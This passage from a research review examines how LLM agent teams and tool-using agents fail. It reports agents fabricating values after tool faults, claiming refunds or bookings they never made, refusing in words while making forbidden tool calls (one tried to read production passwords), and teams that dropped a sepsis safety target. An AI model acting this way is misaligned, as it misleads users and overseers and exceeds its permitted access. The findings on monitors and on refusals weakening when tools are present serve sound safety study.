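Only ChatDev and MetaGPT were tested on the same tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the others. The models are also old, and current ones would fail less often.

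The paper's more lasting contribution is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Specification* problems, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop, made up 41.8% of the failures. *Misalignment between agents*, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's message, made up 36.9%. *Verification* problems, such as checking a result incompletely or incorrectly, made up 21.3%. Another diagram in the paper gives 37%, 31% and 31%, so the exact shares are uncertain.

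In the first trial, three people labeling these failures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they rewrote the definitions, kappa rose to 0.88. Even when people agree on a label, it doesn't establish the cause. If a tester approves the wrong delivery rule, the run contains a verification failure, but the mistake began in the requirements. Cemri and colleagues found that better role descriptions and changes in team structure gave only modest gains, such as 15.6% for ChatDev.

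Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of team structure in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task. On average, teams did about as well as single agents, but a team with a central coordinator did 81% better in financial analysis, where agents can research different questions in parallel. In a planning game where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

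The study is best known for its figures on how much teams "amplify" errors:

| Structure | Amplification of errors in the record of a run |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus links between workers | 5.1 |
| Workers linked to one another | 7.8 |
| Workers that never communicate | 17.2 |

A factor of 17.2 does not mean 17 times as many failed tasks. It is an estimate, from the text that the agents produced, of the extra work caused by poor coordination. Kim and colleagues also give a plainer measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

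(1 − *P*ₜₑₐₘ) / (1 − *P*ₛᵢₙ𝓰ₗₑ),

where *P* is the share of tasks solved. Workers that never communicated solved 37.0% of tasks and single agents solved 46.6%, so the ratio is 0.630 / 0.534, or about 1.2. Across the structures it was between 1.1 and 1.3. The structure with the largest amplification also has no messages between workers, so its figure can't describe mistakes passing from one agent to another. Those workers simply made mistakes separately, and the program joined their results without comparing them. In a regression that included the other measures of coordination, error amplification did not significantly predict success (*p* = 0.658).

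Kim and colleagues also conclude that coordination hurts performance most on tasks with many tools, because a team divides a fixed amount of text among its members and leaves each with less room for using tools. The evidence for this is mixed. Their regression gives a negative coefficient (−0.096, *p* = 0.002) to the product of efficiency and the number of tools. Taken literally, this means that efficiency helps less as tools are added, which would favor teams, since single agents were the most efficient systems. On the task with the most tools, which involved ordinary office work with 16 tools, linked workers did 5.6% better than a single agent and a coordinated team did 1.2% worse. On command-line tasks with only two tools, the coordinated team did 19% worse. How far the work can be divided seems to matter more than the number of tools.

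### Shared files as a second channel

Agents that can edit files can also spread mistakes by overwriting each other's work. Saving a file replaces its earlier contents, whereas posting a message leaves the older messages in the pool. Suppose two agents open the checkout program at the same time. One corrects the delivery rule and saves the file. The other then adds a discount to its older copy and saves that, which restores the wrong rule. Neither agent sees an error, and the correction is lost unless the team keeps old versions.

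In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens. Teams of five agents analyzed a dataset, repaired a library with eight planted bugs, and extended another library. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with ten trials for each combination of team, model and task.

The LATTE system gives a team of agents a shared graph of subtasks that works much like Claude Code's task list. Workers can propose new subtasks, and a lead agent can reassign stalled work or ask a second agent to verify a result.

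| Average per trial | LATTE | Leader and workers | Equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites of another agent's earlier work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
| Simultaneous edits to the same function | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Characters written and later discarded | 5,236 | 45,436 | 78,062 |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

The equal agents overwrote one another most, yet their accuracy was not significantly below LATTE's (*p* = 0.16), and they repaired every planted bug. One likely reason is that the program gave all the agents fresh test results at the start of each round, which could reveal that one agent had erased another's repair. But the team used 419,000 tokens per successful trial, compared with LATTE's 148,000.

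MetaGPT scored 33.9%, the lowest of the five arrangements tested. Mieczkowski and colleagues trace this partly to its chain of documents. Each role worked from the previous role's output rather than the files the task supplied. The Architect chose file names and locations in advance, and the Engineer followed them even when the task expected the programs somewhere else. The agents also settled on a plan before running any code, so they could not adjust when the real bugs turned out to be elsewhere.

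MetaGPT's QA Engineer wrote and ran tests for up to five rounds. But tests of the Engineer's program can pass while the files that need repair remain unchanged. The agents' documents can be consistent with one another but not match the environment.

The comparison is a little unfair to MetaGPT. Mieczkowski and colleagues used the original 2023 code, which its makers designed to build new software from a description, but two of the three tasks started from existing code. The low score shows how a fixed plan performed in an unsuitable setting, and is only weak evidence about message pools in general.

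### When no agent checks the whole

A shared workspace lets every agent inspect the team's combined work, but an agent with a narrow task may never do so. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams served business goals better but were less aligned, meaning they behaved less as their developers intend. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Aligning AI Teams*.

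In the main experiments, a manager divided a programming job among eight coders, who shared a set of files but could not message one another. All the agents could run commands. One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

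The team could not meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Each treated patient cost $4,000 and each of the others cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up, and by how much.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about one with Sonnet 4.6 and five with Opus 4.1. When the job was recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's gap on one job therefore did not reliably predict its gap on the other.

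Another model read the transcripts and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why people in a crowd may fail to help a stranger. The coders had the tools to run the complete program, but each was responsible for only one part.

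Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies. Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped the two strongest models somewhat on the sepsis task, but was unreliable overall. A written safety specification, which the manager published to all the coders, gave a modest, uneven improvement. Making one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, usually helped more. Using both the specification and the lead was the most reliable remedy.

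They also estimated how much of each improvement came from more testing, finding and fixing. They compared each arrangement with the plain team, then repeated the comparison while holding those three behaviors constant in a regression. If the behaviors explain an improvement, it should be smaller in the second comparison.

| Arrangement, sepsis task | Gain in cases caught, in points | Gain with the three behaviors held constant |
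|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's effect disappears in the last column, so the lead seems to work by getting someone to test the complete program and fix it. The specification's effect barely changes, so it apparently made each coder more cautious within its own part but didn't lead anyone to check the whole program.

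This analysis can't prove the cause, because runs in which agents tested more may have differed in other ways. On the news task, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models tested were Claude models, so the remedies may work differently for other models.

The safety specification reached the coders the same way the mistaken delivery rule reached its readers. One agent wrote it, and every coder built on it. If the manager had put the wrong safety target in the document, all eight coders would have received it, which is a good reason to have a lead test the finished program.

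## What happens when the tool itself gives a wrong or partial answer?

A lead agent that tests the finished program relies on the test's result, but tools can also be wrong. A database can refuse access, return half a table, or confirm a change it never made. Prompt-only agents call no tools, so they never encounter these faults directly.

### What a tool reports and what it did

A tool's response can misreport what the call did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calls a tool *atomic* if its response accurately reports how the call changed the environment. Many real tools are not atomic. For example, if the connection drops just after a server sends an email, the agent gets an error even though the email was sent.

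| Fault | What the agent sees | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | an error | nothing |
| Timeout | an error after a wait | nothing, or the whole action |
| Truncated data | a normal result | the tool sent only part of the data |
| Stale data | a normal result | the record has changed since |
| Partly completed action | a success message | only some of the changes took effect |
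| False confirmation | a success message | nothing changed |

An agent can tell when a tool refuses a request or times out, but it usually gets no sign of the other four failures. After a timeout, the agent knows that something went wrong but not whether the action took effect. If it tries again, it may send the same email twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested retries after tool errors in a simulated system where an agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. They ran each condition 25 times. At the highest fault level, an agent that just retried after an error repeated an action in 72% of runs. When the software around the tool first checked whether the action had already taken effect, repeats fell to 20%. In a separate comparison, checking without ever retrying did about as well as checking and then retrying (roughly 80% success against 72%), so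 most of the benefit came from the check. A developer has to write such a check for each kind of action, and the check can still be wrong if the server briefly shows its old state after a change.

An agent can also claim to have done something it hasn't, even when no tool has returned a false message. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared what customer-service agents told their customers with what the database showed. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, for instance by saying it had processed a $686 refund, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could also check the state of the system. This suggests that having a second party who can check the facts independently helps, though the telecom tasks differed in other ways.

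Such a claim does more damage when the agent acts on it. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking flights never looked at the page that would have shown whether the booking went through. It declared the booking complete and created two calendar events marked "confirmed", with a reservation number and flight times. Anyone who later opened the calendar would have seen what looked like independent evidence of the booking.

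### 2,100 runs with a faulty tool

Kaynar and colleagues, whose truncated revenue table appeared earlier, ran the most detailed of these experiments. Their agents had eight tools for working with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line.

Each of the 30 tasks needed two to seven tool calls and had a known answer. The researchers sabotaged one call in each task, testing nine types of fault, and every task had a second route to the answer that avoided that call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up half the time when the agent tried again, while the other six faults never did. Four agents attempted each task three times under each suitable fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

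A separate model graded each final answer against the known answer. An answer was *fabricated* if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and an *honest failure* if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
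| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost equally often, but Haiku's failures were more dangerous because about half of them were confident wrong answers, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. The paper gives no scores for runs without faults, so the agents might have failed some of these tasks anyway.

The type of fault also made a large difference:

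| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Script ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
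| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In the revenue example, the agent received only half of the table. $32,000 was the correct sum of those rows, but the missing rows held another $16,750, which made the true total $48,750. The agent's only mistake was to assume that it had all the rows. Reading the table again would have returned the same half, but counting the rows by another route could have shown that some were missing.

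The 38.3% fabrication rate may understate the danger of truncated data, because it includes runs where the data was undamaged. In some runs the fault never fired, and in 84 of the 307 where it did, it changed nothing, for example because the result already had only one row. If all 124 fabricated answers came from the 223 runs where the data was damaged, the rate in those runs was 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model in how an agent fails. This conclusion rests mostly on one fault, truncated data. The fabrication rate varies by about 10 points across the other eight faults, but by 20 points between the four agents. In their statistical breakdown, the fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%, so most of the variance is not explained by either alone.

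### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers less often when they had retried a failing call several times, even though retrying uses up their steps. Among runs with faults that never clear up, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer 7.0% of the time and failed honestly 82.2% of the time. Agents that retried it once or not at all fabricated an answer 20.7% of the time.

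The underlying mechanism is called *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts the tool's faulty data on first contact, without questioning it, and bases its answer on it. When the tool returned truncated or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

The retry counts overstate the link between retrying and honesty. Truncated data never produces a visible failure, so runs with it automatically fall into the group with few retries and raise that group's fabrication rate. When the tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. An error message probably leads an agent both to retry and to admit failure, and retrying itself doesn't seem to make it honest.

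Kaynar and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a second experiment. They sabotaged the same call in the same tasks and varied only what it returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A refusal | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When the tool refused a request instead of returning partial data, correct answers mostly replaced fabricated ones, and the number of honest failures hardly changed. This is presumably because a refusal makes it clear that the data is missing, so the agent looks for another way to get it. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 25% of runs with partial data and in none after a refusal. The smallest Llama model did so in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% after a refusal, so the type of failure made little difference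 to it.

Written reasoning reduces fabrication somewhat. When agents had to act without reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with truncated data, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction never to invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it with truncated data (38% before, 40% after). An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

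### When a failure looks like a result

Two other studies find the same difference between tool faults that produce an error message and faults that don't. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, but the tool never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. When the tool reported an error, no answers were dishonest. When it reported success, 45.3% of answers were dishonest if the tool returned a redaction marker in place of the value, 23.3% if it returned garbled characters and 18.6% if it returned outdated information.

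Truncated data produced a fabrication rate of only 3.5% in Sethi and colleagues' study, against 38.3% in Kaynar and colleagues' study. The two studies cut the data in different places. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the value was obviously missing, whereas half a table of sales can still be added up to give a total. The 45.3% also needs some care, because it counts repeating the redaction marker as if it were the answer, which a user would notice more easily than an invented balance.

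Sethi and colleagues then checked the standard instructions in nine widely used agent frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. When the model had to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. But every tool result in the test was unusable, so the test couldn't show how often the extra line would make a model reject good data.

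In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 tasks with simulated tools. Agents could recover by retrying, finding another route, or stopping when no route existed. With a prompt that warned of possible faults, they recovered from 81% of temporary errors and 38% of permanent ones. When the tool returned a wrong value instead of an error, they recovered from only 28% of temporary faults and 18% of permanent ones.

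These wrong values often contained something absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock, so a careful reader could have caught many of them. The warning helped some models a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with temporary wrong values rose from 7% to 43%, but was still well below its rate of roughly 70% without faults.

Larger models may not solve the problem quickly. Among the six open models in the study, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is weak evidence for a trend, because there are only six models, and they come from several developers and differ in much more than size.

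### Checking the answer against the tool's output

Kaynar and colleagues tried to catch fabrications with a Monitor, a second, stronger model that watches the agent. An early version only judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 times versus 46).

The later version leaves most of this judgment to ordinary code, which makes three checks:

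- If the answer contains specific values, at least one of them must appear in a tool's output.
- If the answer contains no values to check, the agent must restate its result.
- If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.

The Monitor waits until then to judge whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked. If the Monitor rejects an answer, the agent can revise it once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a correct run. The Monitor also advises the agent during the task once an error has appeared.

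With this system, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama agents improved most, each by more than 20 points in correct recovery. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cautious, and its correct recovery fell by 5.7 points while its fabrication fell by 6.9. A stronger model was also giving advice along the way, so we can't credit the whole gain to the checks.

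The system helped much less with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Checking an answer against tool output can show that the agent invented a number, but not that the tool left something out. In the revenue example, the code would add up the rows the agent had retrieved, get $32,000 and accept the answer. In most runs with truncated data, the Monitor never acted, because it responds only to errors and truncation doesn't cause one.

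### One wrong argument

A tool that works correctly can also mislead an agent if it receives the wrong request. For example, an agent might ask for the weather in London, but the tool receives a request for Manchester and returns Manchester's weather. No error appears because the request is well formed.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often such a mistake reaches the final answer. In tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument, such as a city, date or patient identifier, with a plausible wrong one. Gurram compared each altered run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, for 1,085 pairs across seven models.

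The error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs only the altered run was wrong, and in 47 only the clean run was, so the net effect is

(286 − 47) / 1,085 = 22.0 percentage points,

with a 95% confidence interval from 18.4 to 25.5.

This average includes many runs where the altered call never executed properly. In the 376 pairs where it did, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, and two thirds of the tasks that the agent had solved in the clean run went wrong. These pairs were selected by what happened after the change, so the figures describe those runs but aren't a clean causal estimate. In more than half of the 286 newly wrong runs, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. It had usually written the right argument originally and didn't notice that the result was about something else.

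Two models seemed almost unaffected. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%, but it executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so a wrong argument could not have affected those runs. Measuring only the drop in performance would have ranked one of the worst agents in the study among the most robust.

The grading method mattered just as much. Gurram's main measure compares each answer with what the correct tool calls would have returned. When a panel of three language models graded the same pairs, the estimated effect was only 2.5 points. The panel was given a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the correct values, so it couldn't distinguish a right temperature from a wrong one. An earlier version of the study relied on similar graders, and Gurram has withdrawn several of that version's claims.

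### Results from calls that never happened

Gurram also counted how often agents reported a tool's result without using a tool. Across 13 models, this happened in 0% to 42.5% of runs. These figures are lower bounds because the counting rule misses some cases.

Much of this came from the program around the model. In nearly all the commercial models' runs without a tool call (462 of 469), the model wrote its request for the tool and its final answer in a single reply. The program accepted the final answer and ended the run before executing the request. The model had, in effect, filled in the result it expected from the tool. Stopping the model's reply as soon as it writes a request would remove much of the problem. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs under this program and in 93.5% when it used a built-in function-calling format.

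These were mostly older models, and Gurram's program hid the exact names of each tool's required arguments from them, which caused many failed calls, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. But they show that a team's record can contain a tool result that no tool produced, and a teammate who reads only the agent's message can't tell it from a real one.

### Reflecting, diagnosing and trying again

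A natural remedy is to have the agent think about what went wrong. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, compared a plain ReAct agent with Reflexion, a design in which the agent also writes a critique of its failures and uses it to revise its approach. The benchmark measures reliability as

*R*(*k*, ε, λ),

the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts when the user's request has been reworded to degree ε and tools fail at rate λ. A request might contain synonyms, irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. The tool faults included timeouts, limits on the number of requests, and partial or outdated data.

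Reflexion did worse than the plain agent under this combined stress. Its overall reliability score was 0.875, compared with 0.900, and it recovered from 35 of 52 faults (67.3%), compared with 38 of 47 (80.9%). Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify the effect of faults, and Reflexion did use more extra tool calls per fault.

The evidence for this is slight, since there were only 20 tasks, with two attempts at each setting. With the most heavily reworded requests, the plain agent succeeded in 90.0% of runs and Reflexion in 86.3%, a difference of three runs out of 80. The difference in recovery rates is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that reflection didn't help than that it did harm. After a timeout, the agent needs to try again, and a long critique of its reasoning adds little.

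In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a self-healing orchestrator, a control program that watches for signs of failure, diagnoses the likely cause, chooses a repair to match and checks whether it worked. The program waits and retries after a timeout, rewrites a badly formed request, fetches fresh data when a record is out of date, and looks for a third source when two conflict. A fixed budget keeps it from trying forever.

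On 100 tasks, the system succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for starting again with a new plan. It helped most when attempts were limited. With only one recovery attempt, it succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for retrying and 88.2% for a new plan. Without the diagnosis step, it lost most of its advantage.

However, a system can diagnose a fault only if it detects some sign of one. When tools returned plausible wrong values with no error, every system without a verifier passed on wrong answers in 13% to 18% of runs. The self-healing system had the highest rate of these when its verifier was switched off, but passed on no wrong answers when it was on.

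The perfect score reflects the design of the test more than how well verifiers work in general. The main benchmark simulated the agents as well as the tools, and each planted error broke a success condition written in advance for that task. In a small trial with a live model, all three recovery methods solved every task, and when the verifier was turned off, one run out of 30 failed. A verifier for the revenue example would need someone to tell it how many rows to expect.

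### Better evidence, and misplaced trust

A tool gives an agent facts that no amount of discussion could produce, but the agent may believe it when it is wrong. A little arithmetic shows how the two effects balance. Let *e*₀ be an agent's error rate without the tool, *e*₁ its error rate when the tool works, and *e*₂ its error rate when the tool is silently wrong. If a share *f* of the results is silently wrong, the tool reduces errors overall as long as

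*f* < (*e*₀ − *e*₁) / (*e*₂ − *e*₁).

If, for illustration, an agent errs 40% of the time without a tool, 10% when the tool's result is correct and 70% when the result is silently wrong, the tool reduces errors as long as fewer than half of its results are silently wrong. For something like an account balance, an agent without the tool can only guess or decline, so almost any working tool improves its accuracy.

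By this count, an agent usually does better with a tool than without one, but the formula treats all errors as equally harmful. An agent without a tool may say that it doesn't know the balance, while one with a faulty tool may state an exact wrong figure and cite the database as its source. People and other agents are then less likely to question the figure.

The benefit can be large when the tool measures the finished work. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents designed 3D parts in computer-aided design software. Agents that worked in a single pass claimed success for a faulty part in 22 of 156 runs, and 64.1% of their parts were correct. Agents that had to measure the part before claiming it was finished made false claims in 5 of 156 runs, and 77.6% of their parts were correct. These agents could also revise their work, which probably explains some of the gain. Such a measurement is hard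 to misread because the agent knows from the request what the number should be.

The agent in the revenue example had no such number to compare with. If it had posted its $32,000 total to a team's shared message pool, a teammate who added up the same rows would have confirmed the wrong total, but one who queried the database separately might have found the missing $16,750.

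## Do agents act as cautiously with tools as they do in conversation?

A tool can also work correctly when the agent should have declined to use it. Suppose a school gives an assistant a tool for looking up student records, and a user asks for a classmate's file that they have no right to see. The assistant may write that it can't share private records but still call the tool and fetch the file in the same run. A teammate that sees only the message in the shared pool will conclude that the assistant refused.

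Some researchers compare an agent's words with its tool calls in a single run. Others give a model the same request with and without tools, to see whether it is less cautious when it can act. The two methods can give different results, because an agent whose tool calls match its words can still be incautious if it openly agrees to everything.

### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models say with the tool calls they make. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, law and education, and collected 13,533 runs with requests that the models should have declined.

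They scored the tool calls and the text separately. Ordinary code checked each run for a forbidden tool call, which in most fields meant any call to a tool described as holding sensitive data. Another program searched the model's final message for the wording of a refusal and for personal details planted in the data. A run counted as a "gap" if the model made a forbidden call but its final message contained a refusal and none of those details.

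The models' standing instructions were neutral, safety-reinforced or designed to encourage tool use. The safety-reinforced version told the model to check that each action was authorized and, if one wasn't, to explain why it could not comply. The table shows percentages of runs.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety-reinforced | Gap, neutral | Gap, safety-reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
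| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 21 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 4 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 7 | 4 |

Even with safety-reinforced instructions, the models refused in words but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. Nearly half of these (108) were in legal scenarios. The share is larger among only the runs where the model refused in words, and it ranges from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of the 266 runs where it refused in words.

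Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message, so a model that fetched a file, saw what it contained and then declined to pass it on counts as a gap in these figures, just like a model that refused a request while carrying it out. In the first case, a real system would still have run the query, but the user would not have received the data.

Claude's high score is also due in large part to how rarely it used tools. It called no tools in 74% of its runs with neutral instructions. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call between 76% and 89% of the time.

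Cartagena and Teixeira also tested runtime rules, which software enforces by blocking forbidden calls and removing personal details from tool results. With neutral instructions, the rules reduced the share of runs in which a model both made a forbidden call and revealed personal details, by 6 percentage points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM. The rules had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 10 points or more.

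The design made a deterrent effect very unlikely. A model learned about the rules only when the software blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. A fairer test would tell the model about the rules in advance, or count what it tries after the first denial.

### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira's models always had tools, so their results don't show what the models would have done in conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the two settings using 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three. Each group had a plain chat version of a request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. Half the prompts were harmful, which gave 384 harmful groups for each of five open models.

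Their main measure is

gap = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat).

Dividing by the refusals in chat keeps a model's general willingness to refuse from inflating or shrinking the result.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap, ordinary wording | Gap, pressured wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
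| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's. In a chat test, they would have looked equally safe. Command R had the smallest gap, mainly because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests. All of those calls were unsafe.

The requests in each group had the same intent but different wording. Only the tool versions named particular tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of being asked to use it.

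### Does offering a tool imply permission?

A model may treat a tool in its context as a sign that the developer allows it to use that tool. Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral instructions even told the models to use the available tools to help the user. In one run, Claude recognized a request as an attempt at manipulation but still tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls.

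Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated these influences better by keeping each harmful request the same and changing only the instructions and tools around it. The table shows the refusal rates of eight open models, in percent.

| Model | Conversation | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
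|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the instructions were to answer in prose. Explicitly instructing them to act lowered refusal rates further.

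In conversation, another model judged whether the reply was a refusal, but once tools were visible, any run that didn't call a relevant tool counted as one. A model that followed the instruction to answer in prose and gave harmful advice would therefore have counted as refusing, so the true drop in refusals may be larger than the table shows.

The results are consistent with implied permission, but they don't prove it. An experiment could test this directly by telling the model that it may see a tool but has no permission to use it for the request.

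Implied permission can't easily explain the results in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 11 models harmful requests paired with images, along with tools for zooming in, labeling objects, reading text and running code on the image. These tools don't carry out the harmful request, and the researchers judged only the written answer. All 11 models still refused less often with tools. The share of requests they failed to refuse rose by 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 (from 14.6% to 16.8%, with the difference calculated before rounding), 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

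These increases are much smaller than the drops in Rodríguez and colleagues' study, but the models are newer and the comparison has better controls. The average increase for five commercial models was 3.8 points with a stripped-down prompt and 4.2 with the standard one. The failure rate was 34.2% with a fake zoom tool that returned the original image and 34.0% with a real one, so the process of using the tool seems to matter more than the information it returns.

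Takehi and colleagues suggest that the harmful request gets lost among the tool results. When they repeated the request and image just before the final answer, failures to refuse fell by an average of 7.6%. They also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that refuses early would probably make fewer tool calls anyway.

### Measuring refusal inside the model

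Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside their five models. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. They averaged these vectors over harmful chat requests (μₕ) and over harmless ones (μ₀), and used the difference to define a direction:

*r* = (μₕ − μ₀) / ‖μₕ − μ₀‖.

For a new prompt with vector *x*, the refusal signal is *r* · *x*, which measures how far *x* points in the direction of *r*. The signal was measured just before the model began its reply, whether that reply was a message or a tool call.

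The signal was weaker with tools in four of the five models and unchanged in Llama. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. If we pick one prompt that led to an unsafe call and one that didn't, the first has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

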